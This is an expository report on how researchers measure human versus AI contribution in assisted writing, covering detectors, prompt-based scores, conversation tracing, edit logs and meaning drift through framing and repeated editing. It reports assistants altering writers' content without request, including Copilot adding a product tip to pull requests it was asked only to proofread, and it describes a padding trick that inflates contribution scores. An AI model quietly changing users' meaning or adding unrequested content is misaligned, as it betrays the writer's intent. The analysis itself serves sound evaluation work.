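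The team therefore tried stricter extractors. They plotted the log-probability scores against the share of content that remained, and measured the average area between the curves for plain and humanised AI text. This gap was 0.367 with simple shortening and 0.166 when the extractor listed facts. It fell to 0.121 when the extractor put each fact into a fixed record with a subject, action, object, quantity, date and quotation, and matched the number of facts to the reference. Replacing each verb with a standard synonym reduced it to 0.101. The gap between humanised and human text barely changed, from 0.181 with simple fact lists to 0.174 with the strictest extractor, so the improvement did not involve losing human content.

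The remaining gap is large. The total distance between plain AI text and human text is 0.275 (0.101 + 0.174), and more than a third of that lies between two sets of texts that should contain the same ideas. But DIPPER may have changed some of the ideas, as Rajendhran and colleagues suspect, in which case part of the gap is a real difference in content.

Strict extraction also removes qualifications. The record has no field for how certain a claim is, and the instructions require the action to be a verb in its base form, so "may lose" and "will lose" would probably produce the same record. This may be harmless for VOLM's purpose, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding changes in how strongly a writer commits to a claim.

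VOLM's performance outside news is less certain. On student essays, the strict extractor again placed Qwen's texts between Llama's and the students'. The essays scored lower than the news articles, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to students using fewer little-known facts. On peer reviews, which were a major reason for developing the method, they tested only the simple shortening version. It separated Llama's own reviews from all the others, including Qwen's and those DIPPER had paraphrased, so it did not isolate human ideas.

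In the news results, a detainee's name raises the score because the model could not have predicted it. The score would be the same whether a reporter found out the name or copied it from a press release, and an invented name could score just as highly. If the writer's assistant could search the web, it might supply dozens of facts that Llama could not have predicted, without any human effort. A high score therefore shows that the content came from somewhere other than M's guess at the task, but not that the named author supplied it.

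### Other detectors that focus on content

Several projects have built similar detectors for particular kinds of text. For *CoCoNUTS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected about 316,000 peer reviews covering six ways of combining human and AI work. They labelled a review as human if a person wrote it and an AI only polished or translated it, as AI if a model supplied the content, and as mixed if a model added and removed points. Their trained detector, CoCoDet, had a macro F1 above 98% on these three classes. The best general LLM reached only about 59% when told to ignore style and shown one example of each class.

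The 98% figure is probably too high for real reviews, because the same models and prompts produced the training and test data. The labels are also correct only if polishing leaves the content unchanged, but Belem and colleagues found that rewording by a model often changes how certain a claim sounds. A review could be labeled human even if polishing had turned a possible flaw into a definite one.

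*Sem-Detect* (2026) compares a peer review's claims with those in other reviews of the same paper. AI-generated reviews share more claims with each other than human reviews do, even when the human reviewers used an LLM to refine their wording. The detector combines this overlap with features of the text, and it misclassified fewer than 3.5% of AI-refined human reviews as AI-generated. The method suits peer review because several reviews respond to the same paper. For a newspaper column, the evaluator would have to generate the texts for comparison, and the result would then depend on the prompt, as it does for VOLM.

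A detector can also predict the source of the content and the source of the expression separately. In *D2C-Routing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on HART's texts to make both predictions and combine them into one of the four types. For content it uses cues such as how a text refers back to the same people and things, and for expression it uses word choice and rhythm. With the cut-off for each type set to allow 1% false positives, it found 86% of the texts on average. The hardest task was distinguishing AI content with human expression from text that was AI throughout. This may be partly because machines helped produce some of HART's human expression.

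### Common ideas and intended ideas

All these methods measure how typical a text's ideas are of a language model, but people can have typical ideas too. Someone who writes that exercise improves health, mood and productivity may have thought of all three points alone, even though a model would also produce them. Sharma and colleagues say that people can write low-scoring texts, and advise against using VOLM to prove authorship or punish anyone.

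IdeaLens seems to make such mistakes rarely in long, ordinary writing. It flagged 0.6% of human documents on average, and only one of about 10,000 web pages from before ChatGPT. But the rate varied between collections, reaching 4.8% in one and 14% in another where AI had edited people's texts. People who write formulaic texts for a living can also face a high risk even when the average is low.

A detector can also mistake a model's idea for the writer's. This can happen when the user asks for an argument that few people would make, or takes an idea from a model that the detector has never encountered. Neither method credits the writer for choosing among a model's ideas. A writer who reads thirty suggestions from a chatbot and recognises the one good argument has contributed judgement, but the finished text looks the same as if the chatbot had offered only that argument.

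A score like this can help an editor decide when to ask for drafts and prompts, if the editor treats a low AI score as weak evidence. The score can't show whether an assistant changed what its user meant. Suppose two people publish the same column calling for a permanent bus lane. One wanted a permanent lane, while the other proposed a trial and the assistant changed the proposal. Any method that uses only the finished text and the headline must treat the two columns alike.

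## Measuring contribution from prompts and writing records

The two writers' prompts would show which of them had asked for a permanent bus lane. Researchers can also use prompts, chat logs and saved drafts to estimate how much of a text came from the writer and how much from the assistant. The estimates depend on the method's definition of a contribution and on how complete the record is.

### How well a prompt predicts the text

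Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure how much easier a text is to predict once a language model has seen what the user typed. Like VOLM, their score uses surprisal:

φ = 1 − I(y | x) / I(y)

Here x is the user's input and y is the finished text. I(y) is the text's total surprisal under a model without the input, and I(y | x) is its surprisal under a model given the input. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a text with a surprisal of 100 nats without the input and 40 with it (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The score is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6, so the input explains 60% of the surprisal.

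If someone pastes in a complete draft and asks for light polishing, the result is easy to predict from the input, so the score is high. If they supply only a title, the model has to make up most of the details, so the score is lower.

To test this, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. Language models then produced new versions from the full text, a summary, the title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. Scores were highest for versions made from the full text and fell in that order. Three annotators also saw 1,500 pairs of outputs with their prompts and chose the one in each pair with the greater human contribution. The majority's choice matched the score's ranking in 96% of pairs.

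Several features of the test made agreement easier. The team excluded pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, which were the closest cases. The annotators' instructions defined human contribution as the information in the human input relative to the total information in the output. The score is meant to measure the same thing, and the definition gave annotators no reason to mark down information they thought was trivial. GPT-3.5 also wrote all the summaries that stood in for a person's key ideas. The result is good evidence that the score tracks how much information a prompt supplies, but not that the information matters or that a person thought of it.

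The score also depends on things that have little to do with the writer's effort. When Xie and colleagues asked a model for longer articles from the same titles, the scores fell because the titles explained a smaller share of the text. Making the model's word choices more random also lowered the scores. An evaluator should therefore compare only texts of similar length that come from similar settings. Xie and colleagues warn against equating the score with creativity or originality.

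For texts without a recorded prompt, they estimate the smallest contribution that a person must have made. They replace the surprisal given the prompt with a fixed allowance b for each token:

estimated φ = 1 − b / average surprisal per token

For Llama 3.1 8B, b is about 0.55 nats, so a text that averages 1.1 nats per token gets an estimate of 0.5. This version agreed with the annotators on 93% of the same pairs. But, like older detectors of AI prose, it can't distinguish an odd phrase from an original idea.

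### Random codes that raise the score

Xie and colleagues tried to inflate their own score by telling a model to use rare words or mimic human writing, and found the score robust to both. Amin and colleagues found a simple trick that works, which they call specificity padding. They add a few random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to the prompt and ask the model to copy them into the text.

Adding eight meaningless codes to a request that otherwise contained only a title raised Llama's average score from 0.55 to 0.75 on 300 news items. In a subset of 30 items, the codes added 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while replacing the title with a summary of the article's key ideas added 17. Across seven models, the codes raised the average score by 13 to 27 points.

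Those comparisons involve different articles, since the model writes a new one for each prompt. To rule out differences between the texts, Amin and colleagues devised a context-swap audit, which keeps the text the same and changes only the prompt shown to the scoring model. They added a line of eight codes to a finished article, then scored it with a prompt containing the same codes, one with no codes, and one with different codes in the same format.

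Adding the matching codes to the prompt raised the average score by 32 to 51 points, depending on the model. The score rose for all 2,100 combinations of model and article. Llama's average for the same texts rose from 0.17 to 0.68, which would change the verdict from mostly machine to mostly human. Mismatched codes also raised scores because they revealed the format, but scores with matching codes were still 16 to 29 points higher.

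Some of this gap is appropriate, because a score for how much a prompt contributed should fall when part of the prompt is missing from the record. The problem is that the missing strings add nothing to the article. The size of the gap also shows how much an incomplete record can matter. Articles that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with the codes worked into them averaged 0.85 when scored with the full prompt and 0.15 when the codes were left out of the prompt. A company that logs everything its assistant receives and a teacher who sees only what the student typed could reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

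The estimate that uses no prompt also fails. Adding eight random codes to Llama's articles raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.68 simply because random characters are hard to predict.

### Why a few strings can outweigh an argument

Amin and colleagues explain these results with an identity. If an evaluator divides a text into consecutive parts, the score of the whole is a weighted average of the scores of the parts:

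φ = Σ wₖ φₖ

The weight wₖ is part k's share of the text's total surprisal without the prompt, and φₖ is that part's score. The identity holds because the surprisals of the parts add up to the surprisal of the whole text. A part's weight therefore depends on how hard the part is to predict, not on its length or importance.

In the paper's example, the body of an article has 400 nats of surprisal and a score of 0.40. A line of codes has 100 nats and a score of 0.95, since the prompt almost completely determines it. Weighting each score by its share of the total nats gives 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. The direct calculation gives the same answer, since the prompt reduces the total surprisal from 500 nats to 245 (240 for the body and 5 for the codes), a 51% reduction.

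The identity also predicts when padding will fail. Codes pull the overall score towards their own, so they help most when the rest of the text scores low. Amin and colleagues checked this by adding a line of eight codes to articles that Llama had written from different kinds of input.

| Input | Score without codes | Change with codes in the text and prompt | Change with codes in the text only |
|---|---|---|---|
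| Full draft to polish | 0.846 | −0.004 | −0.364 |
| Summary | 0.708 | +0.054 | −0.397 |
| Title | 0.536 | +0.137 | −0.366 |
| Subject | 0.488 | +0.143 | −0.353 |

Many newspaper columns contain names, figures and quotations, which, like random codes, are hard to predict and easy to copy. As with VOLM, a writer would get a good deal of credit for pasting in names from a press release but might get very little for a decisive objection in plain words.

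For the same reason, the score is a poor way to find content drift. Suppose the bus rider's letter has a surprisal of 100 nats and the rider's draft explains 85 of them, for a score of 0.85. The assistant then replaces the rider's proposal by changing "for a year" to "for good." If that change leaves another 4 nats unexplained and the total stays about the same, the score drops only to 0.81.

Amin and colleagues list several limits to their critique. They tested only English news articles and scientific abstracts, with one ordinary and one padded output per item, and the table above comes from 30 articles by a single model. Each model scored its own writing, which may have made the scores more sensitive to exact strings. The codes are also conspicuous. In a small pilot of less obvious tricks, requiring two rare words raised the score by only about 3 points, and swapping in rarer synonyms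 lowered it. Whether a code is meaningless also depends on the task, since an identifier may be the essential content of a laboratory protocol. And if someone defines contribution as all the information a prompt supplies, the codes count as contribution.

Amin and colleagues recommend reporting which passages the credit comes from, so readers can judge whether those passages matter. Removing codes and numbers before scoring would be a poor remedy because it would also remove real measurements.

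### When the prompt may be machine-written

Even a perfect measure of what a prompt contributed would not show who wrote the prompt. Suppose two people give an assistant the same detailed prompt and receive the same column. The first worked out the arguments alone, while the second got the whole prompt from another chatbot. Their transcripts are identical, so any method that uses only the transcript must give both the same score.

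If the first person's true contribution is 0.8 and the second's is 0, a method that answers 0.8 is right about the first and wrong by 0.8 about the second. Answering 0.4 is wrong by 0.4 in both cases, and no other answer has a smaller maximum error. Amin and colleagues prove the general version:

largest possible error ≥ D / 2

D is the difference between the highest and lowest contributions that are consistent with the record. Neither a better model nor a human expert reading the same chat can reduce this error, because the missing information isn't in the transcript. The error can arise even when nobody is being deceptive. An assistant may automatically add web pages, templates or hidden instructions to what the user typed, and scoring the whole input as the user's credits them with all of it.

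The bound describes only the worst case. If nearly all the students in a class write their own prompts, a method may be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a student who didn't. Such scores are therefore better suited to studying groups than to judging individuals.

Other evidence can narrow the range. Suppose the person in the example had written down half the arguments by hand in a supervised class. The lowest possible contribution would then be 0.4, D would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the best available answer, 0.6, could be off by at most 0.2.

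### Tracing requirements through a conversation

A chat log also contains the order in which things happened, which a likelihood score ignores. CoTrace, which Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, developed, uses language models to find out who set the goals of a piece of work and when:

1. A model splits each message into small actions, such as asking for a change or supplying a draft. It links each action to an intended outcome, such as "a letter about the bus lane", and labels it as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither.
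2. For each outcome, a model lists the requirements, which are conditions that a reader could check with a yes or no. "The letter must mention parking" is one. The system records when someone creates, revises or deletes each requirement.
3. The system finds earlier messages that resemble the one in which the requirement first appeared. A model then judges whether the actions in them influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all, and scores the strength of any influence from 1 to 5.
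4. The system adds up the scores for the person and the assistant, separately for shaping goals and carrying them out.

The most distinctive part of CoTrace is its measure of indirect influence. Suppose the assistant drafts a letter that mentions shop owners, and the rider replies, "Say something about parking too." CoTrace credits both the rider, who created the requirement, and the assistant, whose draft prompted it. It can't establish that the rider would have forgotten about parking without the draft, since that would take an experiment.

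Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations with commercial chatbots, 293 of them about writing. Depending on the type of task, the models did 11–26% of the work of shaping goals and 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. They had a larger share in shaping details, introducing 33% of the individual requirements in conversations about academic writing and 47% in those about data analysis.

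These figures describe who gave the instructions, not who supplied the ideas. The prompt for the second step tells the model not to count "content itself" or advice as a requirement. If the rider asks for a persuasive letter and the assistant adds an argument about air pollution, CoTrace may treat the argument as carrying out the rider's request. It could also miss the change from a trial lane to a permanent one, because nobody stated permanence as a condition. An evaluator who wants to know where the ideas came from could keep the general method but trace claims instead of requirements, by finding the first prompt, draft or reply that contains each of the final text's claims with its qualifications intact.

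One of the researchers checked a sample of CoTrace's results by hand and judged 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels to be valid. The check covered only what CoTrace extracted, so it doesn't show how many requirements CoTrace missed. Six of the nine errors in the influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these, the user had stated a broad goal and the model had worked out the details, but CoTrace gave the main credit to the user.

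When Kim and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels at random, the models' share of goal shaping changed by less than one percentage point. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but a judge that consistently favours one side can change the result much more. GPT-5.2, the main judge, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant's messages, while Llama 3.1 8B traced 77%. Stronger models agreed more closely. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled influence on the requirements GPT-5.2 had extracted, the two ranked users' contributions to goal shaping similarly (correlation of 0.84).

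Kim and colleagues also showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations. Each person had planned a trip with an LLM and rated both sides' contributions on a five-point scale. After seeing the analysis, they lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the plan by 1.8 points on average and raised the LLM's by 0.5. Nine said they had noticed something new about the collaboration.

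The participants may have become better informed, or they may have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Showing some people altered scores would help to tell these explanations apart. One participant objected that the system gave no credit for the mental work of choosing among the LLM's options. A log can record that someone chose the third suggestion, but little about how carefully they weighed the others.

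A log also does not determine what a contribution is worth. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed the same students' chats with CoTrace and saw broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student a 0 and the other left the same student's grade at 100.

### Measuring how much of a suggestion the writer reused

A simpler approach is to compare the final text with everything the assistant produced. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, break the final text into overlapping sequences of n words. They attribute a sequence to the AI if it appears in one of the assistant's replies, unless the user's prompt for the first such reply already contained it. The score is:

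adoption = sequences attributed to the AI / all sequences in the final text

An assistant that polishes a draft returns many of the writer's own words. Without checking the prompt, the method would count those words as the assistant's.

The choice of n also affects measured adoption. Suppose the rider pasted the source draft into the chat, and the assisted version contains the words "the city should put a bus lane on Mill Street for good". Four of the ten three-word sequences in this passage are new: "city should put", "should put a", "put a bus" and "Street for good". Adoption is 40%. With ten-word sequences it is 100%, because all three contain "put". An evaluator couldn't tell from either figure that the trial had become permanent.

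Jo and Raghavan used ten-word sequences for stories of 250–350 words and three-word sequences for product pitches of 100–125 words. They also tried other sequence lengths and a version based on embeddings, which can match paraphrases. The results correlated with the main measure at 0.94 or above for stories and 0.89 or above for pitches. The choice therefore has little effect on how writers rank by measured reuse, but it can greatly change the percentage for a single text.

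The number of prompts was a poor guide to how much AI text people reused. People who wrote stories with AI but used little of its wording still sent almost three prompts on average. They often asked for complete drafts and read what the assistant offered.

A text can also resemble a suggestion that its writer never saw. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, allowed for this in a study of 47 people who each completed two writing tasks about an O. Henry short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared the unassisted responses with the same suggestions to find out how much similarity to expect when writers hadn't seen them.

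| Similarity to the suggestion | Writer didn't see it | Writer saw it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Words and their grammatical roles | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Matching sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

An embedding similarity of 0.676 is weak evidence of copying, because people who had never seen the suggestion averaged 0.642. The other three measures rose more clearly, though by small amounts. Welzel and Vincent call the study exploratory, and with four related measures, the p-values are only a rough guide.

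The participants' accounts don't closely match the similarity scores. In the analytical task, the suggestion was a complete answer, and similarity in vocabulary and grammar clearly increased. In the creative task, the suggestion was a list of key points, and these two measures hardly changed. Yet 22 people said they had used the list, compared with 15 who said they had used the complete answer. They may have taken ideas from the list and written them up in their own words, which a measure of shared wording wouldn't detect. The study can't separate the effect of the type of task from that of the form of the suggestion, because the two always varied together.

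Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, match whole sentences by theme, which can detect reuse even when the wording has changed. Thirteen climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini to write a report on the stability of a system of Atlantic Ocean currents. The team compared the assistant's first full draft with the final report using two measures:

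retention = draft sentences with a match in the final report / all draft sentences

intervention = final sentences with no match in the draft / all final sentences

Retention was 93.9%, since 123 of the draft's 131 sentences had a match in the final report. Intervention was 58.3%, since 168 of the final report's 288 sentences had no match in the draft. Both figures can be high because the scientists kept most of the draft's themes while more than doubling the number of sentences.

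These formulas resemble preservation and support, but a match requires only a shared theme, not entailment. A sentence can therefore count as retained after an expert has reversed its meaning. The scientists contradicted the draft's claim of full scientific consensus that the circulation was weakening, and they lowered the stated confidence that humans had caused the weakening from medium to low. Retention of 93.9% doesn't mean that the experts accepted that share of the draft's claims.

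Intervention can also overstate the human share. Buck and colleagues treat final sentences without a match as new human work, but about 80% of the revisions after the first draft were AI-generated, so some of those sentences probably came from the assistant. Gemini estimated that AI contributed about 25% of the content of the revisions, though the researchers say this estimate is hard to validate. Comparing the first and last versions can't show how much the assistant contributed, because it leaves out the changes made in between.

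### What revision and keystroke logs add

A revision log stores the successive versions of a text, and a keystroke log also records each key press and pause. Jo and Raghavan saved their participants' text every five seconds, along with the full chat transcripts. An evaluator can use such a record to check whether a claim was in the writer's draft before the assistant mentioned it. A final text and a chat transcript may not be enough, since people often write in an editor without pasting everything into the chat.

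Timing can also help classify a change as drift. Suppose the log shows that the rider asked only for spelling corrections, received the letter with "for good" in it, and sent it four seconds later. The rider hadn't requested the change and almost certainly hadn't read it closely. If the rider instead spent two minutes on that sentence and changed "put" to "build" but left "for good", they are much more likely to have noticed and accepted the change. Even then, asking the rider would provide better evidence than the timing does.

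Logs can also reveal text retyped from another screen. People who are composing usually stop, delete words and go back to earlier sentences, while someone copying may type steadily throughout. For this reason, Jo and Raghavan removed sessions with suspiciously few pauses and corrections. The pattern isn't proof, though, because a fluent writer, or one who has already worked out the text on paper, may type the same way, and a determined cheat can add pauses and mistakes.

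All these records can miss help from outside the tool. Buck and colleagues logged 104 versions of their report and its outline and 1,151 actions in the assistant, but not work such as offline proofreading. Welzel and Vincent told participants not to use other AI tools, but excluded 7 of their 54 recruits for doing so. They identified these people partly from pasted text and completion times, so they might have missed anyone who slowly retyped a chatbot's answer. Jo and Raghavan blocked pasting from outside and switching browser tabs, but participants could still read a chatbot's answer on a phone.

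The makers of writing tools can make it harder to falsify a record after it is created. Amin and colleagues recommend authenticated chat logs, revision histories and content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file that describe how someone made and edited it. A valid signature is good evidence that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but not that the record is complete. An evaluator should therefore also collect the writer's notes and earlier drafts, with consent, and ask about other tools and people who helped. The answers are harder to check than a signature, but they may be the only evidence that the writer first read an argument in another chatbot's reply.

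## Changes that are hard to catch, by accident or by design

An evaluator with both drafts, a complete log and a good list of claims can still miss a change, because readers take more from a text than its separate claims. They also notice what comes first, what the writer treats as settled and which side's argument comes last. An assistant can change all of these while keeping every claim on the list.

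### Meaning that no single claim carries

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people understand more than a speaker literally says. They expect one another to be truthful and have evidence (quality), to give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), to stick to the point (relevance), and to be clear and orderly (manner). They use these expectations to infer what the speaker leaves unsaid. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, give the example of a buyer who asks whether a used car needs any maintenance. The seller replies that it has always run beautifully, which is true, but the car is due for maintenance soon. The buyer assumes the reply answers the question and concludes that the car needs nothing.

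Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature. A speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "It's always run beautifully, but it needs new brakes." An entailment test therefore can't detect implicatures, because it covers only what must be true if the sentence is true.

A presupposition is information that a speaker marks as taken for granted instead of asserting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these markers include definite phrases, such as "the damage to the shops", and factive verbs, such as "realise". A reader who didn't know about any damage may accept that there was some, which linguists call accommodation.

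The invented pairs below come from longer letters about the Mill Street bus lane. A typical claim extractor could produce the same list of claims for both versions in each pair.

| Device | Source draft | Assisted version |
|---|---|---|
| Order and last word | The lane will cost the shops some parking, but it will get people to work on time. | The lane will get people to work on time, but it will cost the shops some parking. |
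| Presupposition | The council doesn't believe the lane will hurt the shops. | The council doesn't realise the lane will hurt the shops. |
| Implicature | The council painted the lane in April. The baker turned 70, and the bakery closed in May. | The baker turned 70. The council painted the lane in April, and the bakery closed in May. |
| Loaded wording | The council plans to remove 20 parking spaces from Mill Street. | The council plans to strip Mill Street of 20 parking spaces. |

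In the first pair, the clause after "but" sounds like the writer's conclusion, so the draft seems to favour the lane and the assisted version seems to oppose it. An evaluator can find the swap by recording the position of each matched claim, and can test whether it matters by asking readers which side the writer is on.

In the second pair, both sentences report that the council expects no harm, but only the assisted version presents the harm as a fact. A reviewer can expose this by removing the negation. "The council realises the lane will hurt the shops" still implies the harm, so the reviewer should list "The lane will hurt the shops" as an added claim. A search for factive verbs, such as "realise", can find the sentences that need this test.

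The change in the bakery example is harder to catch because neither version explains why the bakery closed. The draft suggests that the baker retired, while the assisted version suggests that the lane drove customers away. To catch this, an evaluator could show each version to different readers, ask them why the bakery closed, and compare their answers.

"Strip" and "remove" describe the same loss of parking, but "strip" also conveys disapproval. A stance or tone score might reflect the change, and a reviewer could confirm that "strip" adds only disapproval by putting "remove" back and checking whether any fact is lost.

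An omitted claim is easy to find if it was on the list, but the omission is much harder to judge when the writer asked for a shorter text. Suppose a column has ten reasons for the lane and ten against, and the assistant halves it by cutting two reasons for and eight against. The instruction permits each cut, but the result is one-sided. If the assistant had cut ten reasons at random, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. The evaluator should therefore count dropped claims by side as well as in total.

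Polishing can also remove emphasis. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) examines what happens when a model removes capitals, swearing, repeated punctuation, intensifiers and other features that style guides consider excessive but that help readers judge how strongly a writer feels. The paper distinguishes losses that an informed reader can undo from those that no reader can. Readers who know that an assistant always turns "very late" into "late" and "late" into "a little late" can work out what the writer meant, but they can't if it turns both "very late" and "late" into "late". In either case, comparing one draft with its polished version would show only a missing "very". An evaluator should also polish several drafts that differ in emphasis and check whether readers can still rank them.

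### What framing does to readers

Framing is the selective use of emphasis and omission to shape how readers interpret facts. Powell and colleagues tested its effect with five explanations from the American Diabetes Association's website. The explanations were largely true, but the team thought their order, emphasis and vague wording would mislead people. According to one, being overweight is a risk factor for type 2 diabetes, "but other risk factors", including age and ethnicity, also matter. The team changed "but" to "even though", so that weight became the main point.

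In the experiment, 296 people read five statements about diabetes, presented either as "myths" or as questions. The statements appeared without explanations, with the association's explanations, or with the revised ones. Participants then answered ten true-or-false questions. Among people who saw the statements as questions, the association's explanations cut the odds of a correct answer by nearly half compared with no explanation. The revised explanations roughly doubled the odds compared with the originals, but they weren't clearly better than no explanation.

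The experiment can't isolate the effects of order and wording, because the team also deleted some sentences. One was the statement that most overweight people never develop type 2 diabetes, and a claim list would have shown that it was missing. But the experiment does show that reading largely accurate text can leave people knowing less than if they hadn't read it.

AI-written summaries can also shift opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 people read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate. The researchers then scored participants' opinions on related issues from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

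| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted for a conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, prompted for a liberal framing | 3.67 |

These shifts are small, and the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. Accurate summaries can also include different facts, so an edit that keeps every claim might have a smaller effect.

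Other studies found that AI summaries influenced readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated topics. When a page included an AI summary stressing benefits or harms, readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the summary's position. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reported that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute this to the summaries' more positive framing, though their brevity might also contribute.

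Models often change the framing of what they summarise. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found such changes in 14.5% to 16% of summaries by most of the models it tested, and in 34.5% of those by Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. In news interviews, shifts from neutral to negative were about as common as the reverse, so framing can change often without shifting in one direction overall. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing, especially on science and public health.

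A change in framing may also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of articles from 15 news outlets across the political spectrum. The summaries by Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet were broadly accurate, and they were less politically biased and less negative than the articles. That may help someone reading the news, but it would be content drift if an assistant did the same to an opinion column whose author had asked only for a spelling check.

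### Small changes that add up

Writers often send a text through an assistant several times, perhaps to shorten it, then to fix the ending, then to polish it. Over four versions, the bus rider's "shop owners may lose some parking" might become "may lose a little parking", then "may notice a little less parking", and finally "may hardly notice". A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before could reasonably approve every step. A reviewer who relies on scores can miss gradual change in the same way. If they ignore any change in stance below 0.03 and each of ten edits adds 0.02, they miss a total shift of 0.20.

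Abdulhai and colleagues found that models' revisions moved different essays in a shared direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Random changes would have partly cancelled out. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase their own output up to five times and compared each version with the original. In radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of sentences made more certain grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth rounds, while the share made less certain barely changed.

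For scientific findings, by contrast, most of the change in certainty came in the first round. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing certainty or doubt as the scientific findings. This may have given the models more to remove in later rounds, but the study doesn't establish the cause. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the effect of five edits by multiplying the effect of one by five.

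Much longer chains can change a text completely. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver who received a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Using Thai as the other language, Llama 3.1 8B turned this into:

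- **Round 2:** a lorry driver's fine for damaging a car worth "up to £50,000".
- **Round 10:** a $50,000 fine for a bus.
- **Round 50:** $50,000 in compensation for a bus that a rock had struck.
- **Round 100:** $50,000 in compensation for a small car.

The change in round 2 of translation looks harmless, but by round 50 the penalty has become a payment. Llama's factual accuracy on news articles fell more than four times as fast with Thai as with French. Few people translate a text 100 times, and newer models probably translate better, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as an estimate of drift in ordinary use.

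No simple setting prevents the problem. Mohamed and colleagues reduced the distortion by giving the models a stricter prompt and making their word choices less random, but Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness altogether made changes in certainty more common.

The largest test of repeated editing is DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 kinds of professional document, from recipes to accounting ledgers. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models reversible editing tasks, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. A perfect model would restore the original exactly. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, similarity scores averaged 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. In a longer test of 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60%.

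GPT-5.4's average scores show why the baseline matters. In the last of the ten round trips, its score fell only 0.6 points, from 72.1% to 71.5%. Someone who saw only that change might think the documents were nearly intact, although they had lost 28.5% since the start.

But the averages make the decline look smoother than it was. About 80% of the loss came from single round trips that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. Comparing consecutive versions would have caught many of those failures and shown which edit caused them. Longer documents degraded more. The strongest models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it, so a document could stay the same length even when its content was damaged. Generic similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in the benchmark's own scores.

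The size of the loss may not apply to ordinary prose editing. Splitting and merging a ledger is much more disruptive than polishing a column, and nobody corrected the models between steps. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that working products can reduce such errors with verification steps. Newer models also do better. The version of GPT-4o tested, 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored 14.7% after 20 edits.

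An evaluator should keep the first draft and compare every later version with it to see the total change, and with the previous version to see in which round each change happened. Writers also change their minds, so the evaluator needs a list of the changes that the writer requested or knowingly accepted. If the rider decides in the third round to ask for a permanent lane, that request becomes part of the baseline for later rounds, and the rest of the first draft remains part of it.

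### When someone intends the change

The drift described so far can happen without anyone intending it. But the company that makes an assistant, or an employer that configures it, could also instruct it to change the content of people's writing while keeping their style so that they don't notice.

A company has already configured its AI assistant to insert unrequested content into people's work. In March 2026, the developer Zach Manson posted a screenshot of a pull request (a proposed change to a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub's assistant, Copilot, was supposed to correct typos but had also added a tip about a commercial product, according to heise online's *Advertisement or tip?*. Copilot's principal product manager, Tim Rogers, said the tips were meant to teach developers new ways to use Copilot. TechSpot reported that he later said letting Copilot change pull requests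 written by humans was "the wrong judgment call", and that GitHub disabled the tips.

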